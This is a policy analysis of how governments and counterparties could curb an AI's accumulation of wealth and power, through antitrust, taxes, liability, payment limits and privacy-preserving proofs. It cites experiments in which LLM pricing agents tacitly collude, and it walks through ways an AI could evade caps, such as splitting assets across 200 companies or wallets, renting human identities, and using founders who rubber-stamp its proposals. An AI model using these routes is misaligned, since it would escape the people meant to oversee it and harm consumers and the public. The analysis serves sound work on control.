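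Japan's competition law comes closer to addressing this problem. It dates from the American occupation and the break-up of the country's family-run conglomerates, and it forbids a company from holding so many others that economic power becomes excessively concentrated. One example in the official guidelines is a group with more than 15 trillion yen in assets, roughly $100 billion, and large companies in at least five major industries. The rule applies to the group as a whole, whatever its share of any market. It would apply to an AI's firms only if one company held the shares, so 400 firms with 400 founders would not be covered.

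### How agents keep prices high without agreeing

Sellers can keep prices high without making any agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market in which four sellers each earn 0.20 a round at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34 in that round. If the others then compete for ever, the cut does not pay when

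δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54

where δ is the seller's patience, as in Thompson's model of predation. So moderately patient sellers could keep prices high just by watching each other.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Two GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing products for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to make as much long-run profit as possible and did not suggest cooperation. The agents saw past prices and their own sales but could not send messages. In 21 markets with each of two prompts, they consistently charged more than the competitive price. Prices were lower with the prompt that mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales.

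Fish and colleagues also found part of the reason for the high prices. When they reset their simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged substantially more. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The agents captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

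Other experiments show that the result depends on the competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten markets of up to 1,000 rounds for each of several combinations of competitors, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
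| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion may be harder in real markets, where sellers differ in their aims and data and often have more than four rivals. But mismatched pairs of GPT-5-mini agents still charged 36 and 42 per cent more than the competitive price, compared with 57 per cent more for two patient agents. Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost in most of the tests, but Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little reason to give this instruction and that officials may be unable to check it.

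It is also unclear whether using different models protects customers. Lee had cheap models from four developers compete in groups of four, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79 per cent of the available extra profit with Claude, 72 per cent with Gemini, 24 per cent with DeepSeek and none with GPT, because its prices drifted above the monopoly price. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly better for customers than the average single-model market.

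In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, and DeepSeek earned the most by charging slightly less. An AI could therefore grow richer from a high price set by someone else's agent, which would make it hard to assign blame according to who raised the price.

How a seller connects the model to its business also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full price history and set a price every round. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents saw summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only occasionally. An auditor would therefore need to examine what data an agent receives and how often it acts, as well as the model and the prompt.

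Agents may also divide up markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), competing agents that chose how much of each good to sell ended up specialising in different goods. A human executive who arranged this with a rival would break the law.

All these markets were simulations with a handful of sellers and no newcomers. Evidence from real markets is scarcer, but Australian electricity provides some. Large batteries there store power and sell it when prices rise, and their owners generally leave the bidding to software. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, reports that two programs run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Eschenbaum tested whether each battery bids as if to maximise

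own profit + λ × profit of rival owners' batteries on the same software

where λ is 0 if the owners compete independently and 1 if the batteries behave as though one company owned them. The estimate was close to 1, but only where a program controlled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. The estimated cost to consumers was small, about $5.5 million a year. But 83 per cent of the benefit to other batteries went to those with different owners, so an authority that looked only at ownership would have missed the effect.

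### Cases and statutes on pricing software

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prosecutors have to prove an agreement. EU law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it allows companies to adapt independently to what their rivals do. If two agents independently set the same high price, there may be nothing to prosecute. Fish and colleagues note that a merchant could ask a model whether it would collude, get a sincere-sounding no, and still end up with collusive prices.

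American officials have warned companies against blaming their AI models. In 2026, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm, as it is for an employee, because the algorithm remains under its control. If an AI had escaped its owner's control, this control would be a legal fiction. The company would still owe the fine, but the people who feared the fine could not change the prices.

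The best-known American dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the theory that RealPage was the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the landlords as spokes. On this theory, the landlords did not need to meet, because each gave RealPage confidential data and let it influence their rents. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the claims about ordinary apartment buildings to proceed but dismissed those about student housing. Under a settlement with the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competing landlords' confidential data when recommending a rent, and RealPage may train on such data only once it is a year old.

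The experiments give this approach some support, since prices fell when one of Keppo and colleagues' agents had less data about its rival. But using the same software is not enough for liability. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, because the licences themselves did not restrain competition.

Two states have gone further:

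- New York has banned landlords since December 2025 from setting rents with software that coordinates prices or other terms among them.
- California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also forbids pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier for a lawsuit to get past its first stage.

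Neither law would affect the example firm if its AI set its own prices from public information and left its competitors alone.

### Whether copies of one model are one firm

Suppose the AI in the earlier banking example directs 200 companies with 200 founders, and several of the companies sell invoicing software. If the law treats those companies as rivals, they cannot legally agree on prices. If it treats them as one firm, they can set prices together, because a firm cannot conspire with itself, but their market shares are counted together and buying one another would not change the total.

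Existing law mostly decides whether companies count as one firm by looking at ownership and control. In Copperweld (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In American Needle (2010), it asked whether an arrangement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking". EU law similarly treats companies as one undertaking if one has decisive influence over the others. If one AI advises 200 companies with separate owners, a court would probably begin by treating them as rivals. But if every founder approves whatever the AI proposes, there is only one centre of decision-making in practice. The AI would benefit most if the companies counted as one firm when they coordinated and as 200 when an authority measured their size. A legislature could prevent this by requiring companies that claim to be one firm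 to be treated as one for every purpose.

Separate copies of a model, each working for a different owner, are harder to classify. They may have no common plan and may not need one. Hadfield and Koh describe how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me". Two copies could apply similar reasoning to prices without exchanging a message, though the pricing experiments did not give agents access to each other's code. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells agents that are good at keeping prices high together. The buyers would not need to agree with each other, so a case would have to target the developer.

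The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors is a partial precedent. It generally bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, even without proof that prices rose. An AI is not a person and holds no office, so the ban does not stop it from advising both boards.

### Proposals to widen the law

Some politicians have tried to limit company size. In 2021 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning purchases by companies worth more than $100 billion, and in 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed banning deals worth more than $5 billion. Neither bill passed. American banks already face a milder limit. They generally may not buy another bank if the combined group would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits.

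All these limits apply to purchases, so the example firm could grow past them by winning customers. A cap on total size would stop it, but customers would lose a product they preferred, and companies that humans firmly control would face the same cap. An AI could also get around the cap by spreading its assets across more companies. Taxes on size, which the next section covers, would discourage growth without forbidding it.

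If the thresholds for reporting mergers were lower, officials would see more of an AI's purchases. But the American agencies already receive about 2,000 reports a year, and a much lower threshold would add thousands of ordinary sales of small businesses. A rule that added up each buyer's purchases over several years would be more precise. Under that rule, an AI that bought 400 companies for $100 million each through one holding company would have to report from the second purchase onwards, but if it had 400 founders buy one company each, officials would not know that the AI had directed them all.

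Another approach is to treat companies that share a model as though they had a common owner. South Korea's competition authority already looks past formal ownership by designating the person or company that in practice controls each large business group. Keppo and colleagues cite Gal and Rubinfeld's argument that merger reviews should focus on how similar the merging companies' algorithms are. They also suggest that reviewers ask whether a merger gives pricing systems the same objectives.

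The main objection to counting sellers that share a model as one firm is that popular models have many customers, so a competitive market could look highly concentrated. Ten equal sellers have a concentration index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If six of them use the same model and an authority counts them as one, the index rises to 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. Lee's results also suggest that a shared model can lead to anything from strong collusion to none.

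Eschenbaum's threshold suggests a compromise in which an authority could investigate when one provider makes the decisions for more than about 30 per cent of a market, then test whether the companies behave as one. But the figure comes only from electricity, which is unusually easy to test because every bid is on record and Eschenbaum could recalculate what the price would have been if a battery had bid differently. The same calculation is not possible for a market such as office cleaning. Even with a perfect test, an authority would miss an AI that kept a 5 per cent share of every market, because it would stay below the threshold for an investigation.

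### Rules that would let agents in

Competition law can also speed up accumulation, because authorities sometimes order powerful companies to deal with others. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Orders like this can give people a wider choice of assistants. But a general duty to admit AI agents would also give the example firm a right to reach customers and move money through companies that now refuse its AI.

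American law gives companies more freedom to refuse to deal with others. Trinko also confirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its rivals, so the banks that block outside agents can usually do so lawfully if each decides independently. If they agreed to do it together, they might be organising an illegal boycott, which makes it harder for private companies to jointly keep uncontrolled AI out of a market. A legislature that wanted them to cooperate would probably have to exempt them from competition law.

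The same issue arises for companies that sell access to AI models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how they could disadvantage a competitor through slower service or stricter eligibility rules, which outsiders can hardly detect and the provider can plausibly justify as safety measures. A duty to treat all customers neutrally would prevent some of this. It could also stop Anthropic or OpenAI from cutting off an automaton that had broken no rule.

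Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" to mean how freely agents can trade with the human economy. They point out that it results from many separate choices and that no single company or government controls it. An access duty would take much of that choice away from the companies it covered. A legislature could limit the damage by letting a bank or platform refuse any agent whose principal could not pass a shutdown test.

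## Using tax, liability and spending limits

Besides monitoring, registers, ownership rules and competition law, governments can tax an AI's growth and make people pay for the damage an AI does. Anyone who gives an agent money can also limit how the agent spends it.

### Taxing growth instead of profit

Most countries tax companies on their profit, so a company that spends its surplus on deductible costs pays very little tax. The example firm could deduct its whole server bill, including servers its customers don't need, and report almost no profit. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) raise the same possibility for companies that AI systems run on their own, and suggest that governments might eventually have to tax everything such a system accumulates.

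Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), works out a rate. It imagines an AI that owns all the economy's capital. Each year the AI spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and the government taxes the reinvested part. The AI's capital K changes from one year to the next by

K(next year) = (1 − τ) × γA × K

where τ is the tax rate, A is what a dollar of capital becomes in a year and γ is the AI's patience, from 0 to 1. People live on the revenue. A higher rate gives them more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. On another set of assumptions it is about 11 per cent.

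Korinek and Lockwood chose these rates to raise money and explicitly leave out taxes meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If γA is 1.2, the AI's capital still grows by 15 per cent a year after a 4 per cent tax, so it doubles about every five years. The tax also doesn't apply to what the AI spends on its own goals, which might include lobbying.

If a government charged every company a share τ of its capital at the end of each year, a company that would have multiplied its capital by g in a year would instead multiply it by g(1 − τ). Both companies in the table start with $100,000.

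| Annual charge on capital | Example firm, doubling yearly, after 10 years | Ordinary firm, growing 5 per cent yearly, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102 million | $163,000 |
| 4% | $68 million | $108,000 |
| 11% | $32 million | $51,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $159 |

The 4 per cent charge delays the example firm by less than eight months, but it nearly stops the ordinary firm's growth. Stopping a firm's growth requires a charge of 1 − 1/g, which is 50 per cent for a firm that doubles every year. If the AI's rivals pay the same charge, the time it needs to catch up with them does not change, because both growth factors shrink in the same proportion.

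A progressive charge would be better targeted. *The Agent Economy* proposes taxing the economic surplus that agents generate at progressive rates and spending the money on "universal basic infrastructure". It gives no rates and does not define the surplus. Suppose a government took half of all capital above $10 million each year. The example firm would keep doubling for six years before the charge applied, then add only $5 million a year, reaching about $26 million after ten years. But an AI that directed 200 companies with $5 million each would pay nothing. The government would also have to know which companies agents run, or impose the same charge on every successful human business.

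Legislators are mostly considering taxes on things that are easier to see. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, including taxes on AI revenue, windfall profits and chips, and argues that taxes can check power as well as raise money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill to tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Korinek and Lockwood would limit token taxes to final consumers for now, because taxing businesses discourages useful investment. Under that limit, the example firm would pay no tax on the tokens its AI uses.

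A tax on data centres would raise the firm's server bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has published a draft that would tax the gross receipts of data-centre services. The law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), thinks the draft's cuts to existing tax breaks are more likely to become law than the new tax. Either measure would also raise costs for the firm's honest competitors.

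Companies can also move. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that a country can tax the income from servers on its own soil, but that companies can move the extra profit from owning an AI model anywhere. Under those assumptions, a country that hosts a fifth of its AI computing can tax only a fifth of the income from the hardware. The example firm could register in Argentina, rent servers in a third country and keep its American customers. America could still tax its sales to them, but a sales tax falls equally on a firm that hoards its earnings and one that pays them out.

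Governments could close this gap by agreeing on common rules, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend for digital services. Threatening companies is quicker than reaching such an agreement. In November 2026 President Trump said American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.

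Even a tax that worked would carry a political risk, because a government that depended on the revenue would lose money whenever it slowed the AI down. This is close to the oil-state problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Who pays when an AI does harm

Buterin prefers legal liability to most other regulation because it doesn't depend on today's technology. He would put it mainly on users, since they decide what an AI does. People who have to pay for an AI's mistakes have a reason to choose one that keeps responding to them. He also thinks companies would then have less reason to check identities, close their code or shut out whole regions.

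Some users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and some could not be found. Buterin replies that a developer's average customer could be found and could pay, so developers would still want to sell AI that kept customers out of court. He would also accept liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's application as a base. Under such a rule, that customer might have had to pay if the harm had been catastrophic, and that risk would have been a good reason to secure the application beforehand.

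But every version of liability requires what Buterin calls "legally actionable damage", and the example firm causes none. A competitor that loses its customers to a better product generally has no claim. If the AI eventually took control, it would cause a lot of damage, but there might be no court willing or able to award compensation.

Liability might still help earlier, because a founder who feared a lawsuit would have a reason to read proposals before signing them. *The Agent Economy* treats this caution as a drawback, warning that human sponsors who bear full liability will keep tight control over their agents and limit what the agents can become. On the lawful route, a safety programme would mainly want that tight control. The paper recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually moving to insurance and collateral, which would give sponsors less reason to pay attention just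 as agents became more capable.

Under its insurance model, every agent must carry insurance from one of several competing providers. The insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Premiums depend on the agent's reputation, safety certificates and track record. An AI that traded honestly for years would therefore pay less each year, whatever it planned to do with the money it accumulated.

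Insurance also prices catastrophes badly. Suppose that each year one in a thousand firms like the example firm faces a $2 million claim. A fair premium for that risk is $2,000 a year. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that the firm's AI helps to cause $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss from that is $10 million a year, or 5,000 times the premium. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, so the policy would have an upper limit and the premium would leave out nearly all of the expected loss.

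Compulsory insurance could still be useful if insurers inspected what they insured, as they do with factories. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy until an outsider had watched the owner shut the AI down. But insurers would have little commercial reason to require this test unless a failed shutdown made ordinary claims more likely, so a legislature would probably have to make it part of the insurance requirement.

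Requiring collateral slows a firm's growth slightly even when nobody is harmed. If the example firm had to lock up a tenth of its capital where it earned nothing, it would grow by 90 per cent a year instead of doubling, and have about $61 million after ten years. Tomašev and colleagues add that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as it treats a company. A victim of one company could then claim against all 200 that an AI directed. But this would still require a victim, who would have to prove that the group was coordinated.

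### Limits in wallets, payment networks and charters

Limits built into payment tools apply even when no one has been harmed. The shopping agent's $100 card is a simple example. *The Agent Economy* describes programmable wallets whose code can set a daily limit, allow only some kinds of payment or require approval before a payment goes through. Large payments could need signatures from several independent parties, and a designated body could freeze an agent that behaved dangerously.

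The paper also suggests letting an agent buy compute but not human labour, so that it could not pay people to do what its own safety filters forbid. This would help against an agent that might commission crimes, but less against an AI on the lawful route, which would have more use for compute than for almost anything else. The wallets that would apply this limit can also reinvest a surplus automatically.

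The most common limit is a cap on each transaction, and Knight Capital's loss shows how little such a cap can achieve. Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated system received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, according to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

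A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without checking how many shares Knight had already traded. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

Knight's individual trades were ordinary. It made over 4 million of them, covering 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a cap on trade size would have stopped very few. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. American rules already required brokers to block orders that would take a customer, or the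 firm as a whole, past a preset total.

Knight's software was faulty, not misaligned, and the error was obvious within minutes. An AI accumulating resources over years would be much harder to notice, but its small transactions would add up in the same way. Under a cap of $5,000 per payment, an AI that made 100 payments of $4,900 each day would spend about $179 million a year.

A cap on the daily total is better. If the example firm earned $50,000 a day and could spend only $10,000, it could rent at most about 140 H100 chips at $3 an hour each, even if it bought nothing else. It would still save $14.6 million a year, which it could spend if someone raised the cap. A wallet could prevent that by automatically sending everything above a fixed balance to the owner. However, each wallet provider can add up only the payments it sees, so an AI with 20 wallets at different companies might have 20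 daily limits.

An agent's authority to spend can be set to lapse every month unless a person renews it. An agent whose owner has died or lost interest then loses access to its money without anyone having to find the agent. The wallet or bank account itself has to enforce the expiry date, because an agent that holds its own key can ignore a date that exists only in a legal contract.

A company's charter can impose similar rules. It could require a shareholder vote on any purchase above $50,000, end the company after ten years, or require it to pay out half of each year's profit. The payout would be the strongest of these, because the example firm could then reinvest only half as much. But the firm's founder approves whatever the AI proposes, and she could change the charter, her wallet limits and the monthly renewals. These rules would bind the AI only if changing them required the consent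 of someone who does not rely on its reports, such as an outside accountant or a lender.

### Separate economies for agents

Limits could also apply to a whole market. Tomašev and colleagues describe "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other, perhaps in their own currency. People would supervise the points where agents exchange that currency for ordinary money. This supervision is mainly meant to keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading, but limits at the exchange points could also restrict how much wealth agents take out. If the example firm could convert only $10,000 of agent currency a month, it could take out at most $120,000 a year to hire people, buy shares or lobby, however much it earned inside.

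Such an economy leaks for several reasons:

- It has to be useful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents serve people and businesses that pay in ordinary money. The more of the economy runs through the market, the less its walls protect.
- Compute may be for sale inside. They suggest that people could exchange agent currency for a computing budget or tie it to shared computers. An AI that mainly wanted compute would never need to leave.
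- People can trade around the exchange. A customer could send dollars to an outside account for work that an agent did inside.
- Letting agents in pays. Each bank or shop that admits agents gains customers, while everyone shares the added risk, so all of them have to agree to hold back.

Research on local community currencies suggests fixes such as banning exchange or capping it at a low level, and discouraging hoarding. A currency whose balances shrank by 4 per cent a year would discourage hoarding, but it would slow a fast-growing AI no more than the 4 per cent charge on capital would. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, such as running a university campus's energy grid through an agent market. One operator could control every exchange point on a campus, but that would be the hardest condition to reproduce in a national economy.

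### What one company can do alone

The agent's counterparties (its bank, cloud company, landlord, customers and anyone else who deals with it) can apply several of these measures without waiting for a government to act.

| Lever | What needs a central authority | What a counterparty can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on capital | All of it, with other governments' help against moving | Nothing |
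| Taxes on tokens or data centres | All of it | Nothing |
| Liability | Courts to enforce it, legislatures to extend it | Write compensation into a contract |
| Insurance | Making it compulsory | Refuse customers without cover |
| Collateral | Making it compulsory | Ask for a deposit |
| Wallet and payment limits | Adding up totals across providers | Set limits on the accounts it provides |
| Charter rules | Courts to enforce them | Make them a condition of a loan or investment |
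| Separate agent economy | Holding the boundary, unless nearly everyone cooperates | Keep agents out of its own business |

A cloud company could start now by requiring a person to renew each large customer's account every month, through a channel that the customer's software does not control. Renewal would take honest customers a few minutes. But an AI with no person to do this could take its money to a seller that does not require it, such as Conway Cloud.

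## Weighing the levers against financial privacy and decentralisation

A cloud company that asks a customer to renew an account every month learns almost nothing new about the customer. A limit on an AI's total wealth is much more intrusive, because to apply it officials have to find the AI's accounts and add them up. They could use the same system to add up a person's accounts.

### Why Buterin wants money to be private

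Buterin gave his reasons in an April 2025 essay on privacy. McDonald (2025), in *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can’t Be Trusted*, quotes its central idea, that "whoever has the information has the power". Buterin thinks some people's hope for a society so fair that nobody would need privacy depended on governments meaning well and on people becoming steadily more tolerant. He argues that no major country has broad agreement among its people that the government means well, and that tolerance is now falling.

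He also lists three ways a large collection of personal data can go wrong. People with authorised access can misuse or sell it, hackers can steal it, and a later government can use it against the people in it. The first happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where criminals bribed customer-support workers to copy records, including home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. According to an official filing cited in White's *Posts tagged #privacy*, 69,461 people were affected. Exchanges collect much of this information because the law requires them to identify their customers. Buterin proposes collecting as little as possible centrally and leaving the rest with users.

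Some of his reasons are more practical. On most public blockchains, anyone who has paid you can look up what that address does next. In the June 2025 talk *Getting Serious About Ethereum Privacy*, Buterin (2025) pointed out that other traders can see the price at which an investor's loan will fail, or can jump in ahead of a large order. He also wants votes on a blockchain to be private, for much the same reason that countries use secret ballots. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the network's development, makes the same comparison and has committed to making privacy part of Ethereum's core.

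These concerns affect how he thinks about AI rules. Besides identity checks and surveillance, he warns in the January 2025 essay against "debanking", or cutting people off from banking, which he describes as the state and businesses secretly cooperating to restrict people. An AI policy requiring banks to drop customers who seemed to be fronts for software would come close to this.

If they succeed, Buterin's plans for Ethereum would also make an AI's wealth much harder to see, even a very large balance. Jakobson, in *Vitalik Buterin Unveils Roadmap for Improving Privacy on Ethereum*, describes nine steps that begin with building in existing privacy tools. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum’s Near-Term Privacy Roadmap* describes a later plan to make one user's transactions harder to link and to hide which balances a wallet looks up.

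### What it takes to add up an AI's wealth

To link the 200 companies in the banking example, officials would have to look for subtle signs, such as shared suppliers, similar invoices and payments at matching times. They wouldn't know which 200 of the country's million companies to compare, so they would need records from all of them.

Exempting small accounts does not solve the privacy problem, because someone still has to add up the small amounts to discover that a total is above $100 million. A database that can be used to find everything one AI controls can also be used to find everything a journalist owns and everyone who pays her. A legislature could forbid such searches, but a later one could allow them on the data already collected.

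### Proving where money came from

Privacy Pools is the best-developed attempt at a compromise. Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance*, propose a system in which people can hide their payments and still prove that the money did not come from a known crime. Suppose the example firm pays its foreign designer $1,000 in stablecoins, and she doesn't want the firm to see how she spends it. In simplified form, she would do the following:

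1. Her wallet picks a secret number and scrambles it in two different ways, producing two numbers from which nobody can work out the secret.
2. She deposits the $1,000 in the pool and publishes the first number, which joins a public list of deposits.
3. Later she withdraws the money to a new address. She publishes the second number, called a nullifier, with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from the same secret as one of the deposits on the list. The proof does not reveal which one.
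4. She also proves that her deposit is on a shorter list, called an association set, which leaves out suspicious deposits.
5. The pool stores the nullifier and refuses to accept it again, so she cannot withdraw the same money twice.

If a pool has 500 deposits and the list leaves out three that came from a theft, an honest user can prove that her withdrawal came from one of the other 497 without revealing which one. The thief can't prove this, so any withdrawal he makes will draw attention. Buterin and colleagues call this a separating equilibrium, because honest users have a reason to give this proof and dishonest users can't give it.

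Ameen Soleimani, who co-wrote the paper, defends the idea in a forum discussion, *Ethereum Privacy*. He argues that sharing a pool with North Korean hackers makes honest users' money harder to spend elsewhere, so they benefit from proving that they are not among the hackers. Others object that people should not have to prove their innocence to get privacy. Soleimani's argument is persuasive while the proofs are voluntary, but if every shop and bank began to demand one, people would find it very hard to refuse.

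Someone also has to decide which deposits are suspicious. According to EthSystems' *Privacy Pools*, the company 0xbow has curated the list of approved deposits for the main Ethereum network since March 2025. *Privacy Pools* warns that a curator could manipulate or censor the list, and that nobody has settled how to govern such lists. A short list also gives little privacy. If only five deposits qualified, an observer would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one.

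Proofs of origin do little about lawful accumulation. The example firm's money comes from satisfied customers, so every deposit it made would qualify. It could then withdraw the money to new addresses, and nobody could tell from the blockchain how much it had.

### Proving that a person is in control

The Ethereum Foundation's *Privacy Pools* mentions lists that accept only deposits with an identity check or a "proof of personhood", which shows that a unique human is taking part. The technology for this partly exists. Buterin gives the example of proving that he has a Canadian passport and is over 18 without revealing anything else. A wallet could similarly require proof that a passport holder had approved its latest payments.

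However, a person can take part without being in control. An automaton could pay someone to hold up a passport, perhaps through a site like RentaHuman. Cryptography can prove that a passport holder knows the key to a wallet, but it can't ordinarily prove that no one else knows it, because the key is a number and copying it leaves no trace.

A wallet's code can do better by requiring a person's approval. For example, it might release $10,000 a month only after a signature from a key linked to a particular passport. Anyone could check the rule on the blockchain without learning who the passport holder was. If she stopped signing, the AI could not spend the money, whatever other keys it held. Like the monthly renewal described earlier, this would stop an AI that no longer had a person to sign for it, but it would not stop the AI in the example firm, because the founder would sign every month.

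### Why totals are harder to prove than origins

To prove a lawful origin, the designer has to show that one suitable deposit exists. To prove that she owns less than some cap C, she would have to show that

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ C

where each b is the balance of one of her accounts. A zero-knowledge proof can handle the addition without revealing any balance. But it covers only the n accounts she chooses to include. She can show that she owns something by using its key, but owning nothing else leaves no evidence to show.

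An AI with $1 billion spread across 200 wallets could truthfully prove that each wallet was below a $10 million cap. Privacy Pools are useful because honest users can prove that their money is clean and thieves cannot. Proofs of wallet size would not separate users in this way, because honest and dishonest users would produce the same proofs.

A cap on deposits can work inside a single system that checks identities. Suppose each person registers one secret, which produces ten one-time codes (nullifiers) a month, each good for a $1,000 deposit. The system would refuse an eleventh deposit because it would have to reuse a nullifier. This would limit each person to $10,000 a month without revealing who had deposited what.

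A cap on a person's total wealth, however, would require every bank, share register and blockchain to use the same set of identities. Buterin warns that a single global identifier could be used to shut people out of services, even with nullifiers. Somebody could also use imprisonment or torture to make a person reveal the secret behind her identifier, then work out which actions were hers. A universal cap would therefore create a secret that could expose all of a person's finances, which is the danger that private proofs were meant to avoid.

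An AI could also rent identities. Paying 200 people $1,000 a month each would cost $2.4 million a year, only 0.24 per cent of $1 billion. But if each person had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of telling the authorities, there would be an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one did so in the first year. That person might know only about one wallet and a well-paid signing job, so officials would still have to find the other 199.

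### Tornado Cash and the European rules

Governments have so far been much harder on privacy tools than Buterin would like. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders cannot match them with withdrawals. It has no built-in way to exclude thieves, and North Korean hackers used it. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

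In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the unchangeable code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency privacy program. The law let the Treasury block property, and the court held that the code was not property because nobody could own it. A government that used the same kind of sanctions against an AI without an owner might face the same argument, though it could still block tokens or servers that belonged to somebody. The Trump administration lifted the sanctions in March 2025, which revived a debate about whether Ethereum users should have to depend on outside apps for privacy, according to *Developers Push for Encrypted Mempool, Default Privacy* (Nijkerk and Kessler, 2025).

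Prosecutors did better against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Buterin has publicly supported Storm. The forum post *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy (90 % slash)* cautiously concludes that Ethereum's developers would have no "magical immunity" if they built anonymity into the network itself. Courts could punish the people around Tornado Cash but could not switch off its code, which kept running throughout. An automaton that held its own key on widely scattered servers would present a similar problem.

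The European Union's new limits apply from 10 July 2027, under the same regulation that will define beneficial owners. Banks and cryptocurrency firms will not be allowed to keep anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through coins designed for anonymity. People may still use wallets whose keys they hold themselves, but firms will have to assess the risk of transfers to and from those wallets. Supervisors will presumably have to decide how much weight to give a Privacy Pools proof.

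The rules will stop an AI acting without a human from using a careless exchange. They won't affect the example firm, whose founder identifies herself, or payments between two private wallets.

### Sheep and wolves

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that finding every wolf would take a dominant power that watched everyone, and that without such a power, each country's surveillance would alarm the others. He adds that a powerful AI could subvert these top-down defences and use them to attack.

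Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when it is available, but thinks it isn't available for some dangers, such as murder. He would decide case by case, and he thinks AI is a case where hunting is necessary. He writes that it may be tolerable for some weaker systems to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones.

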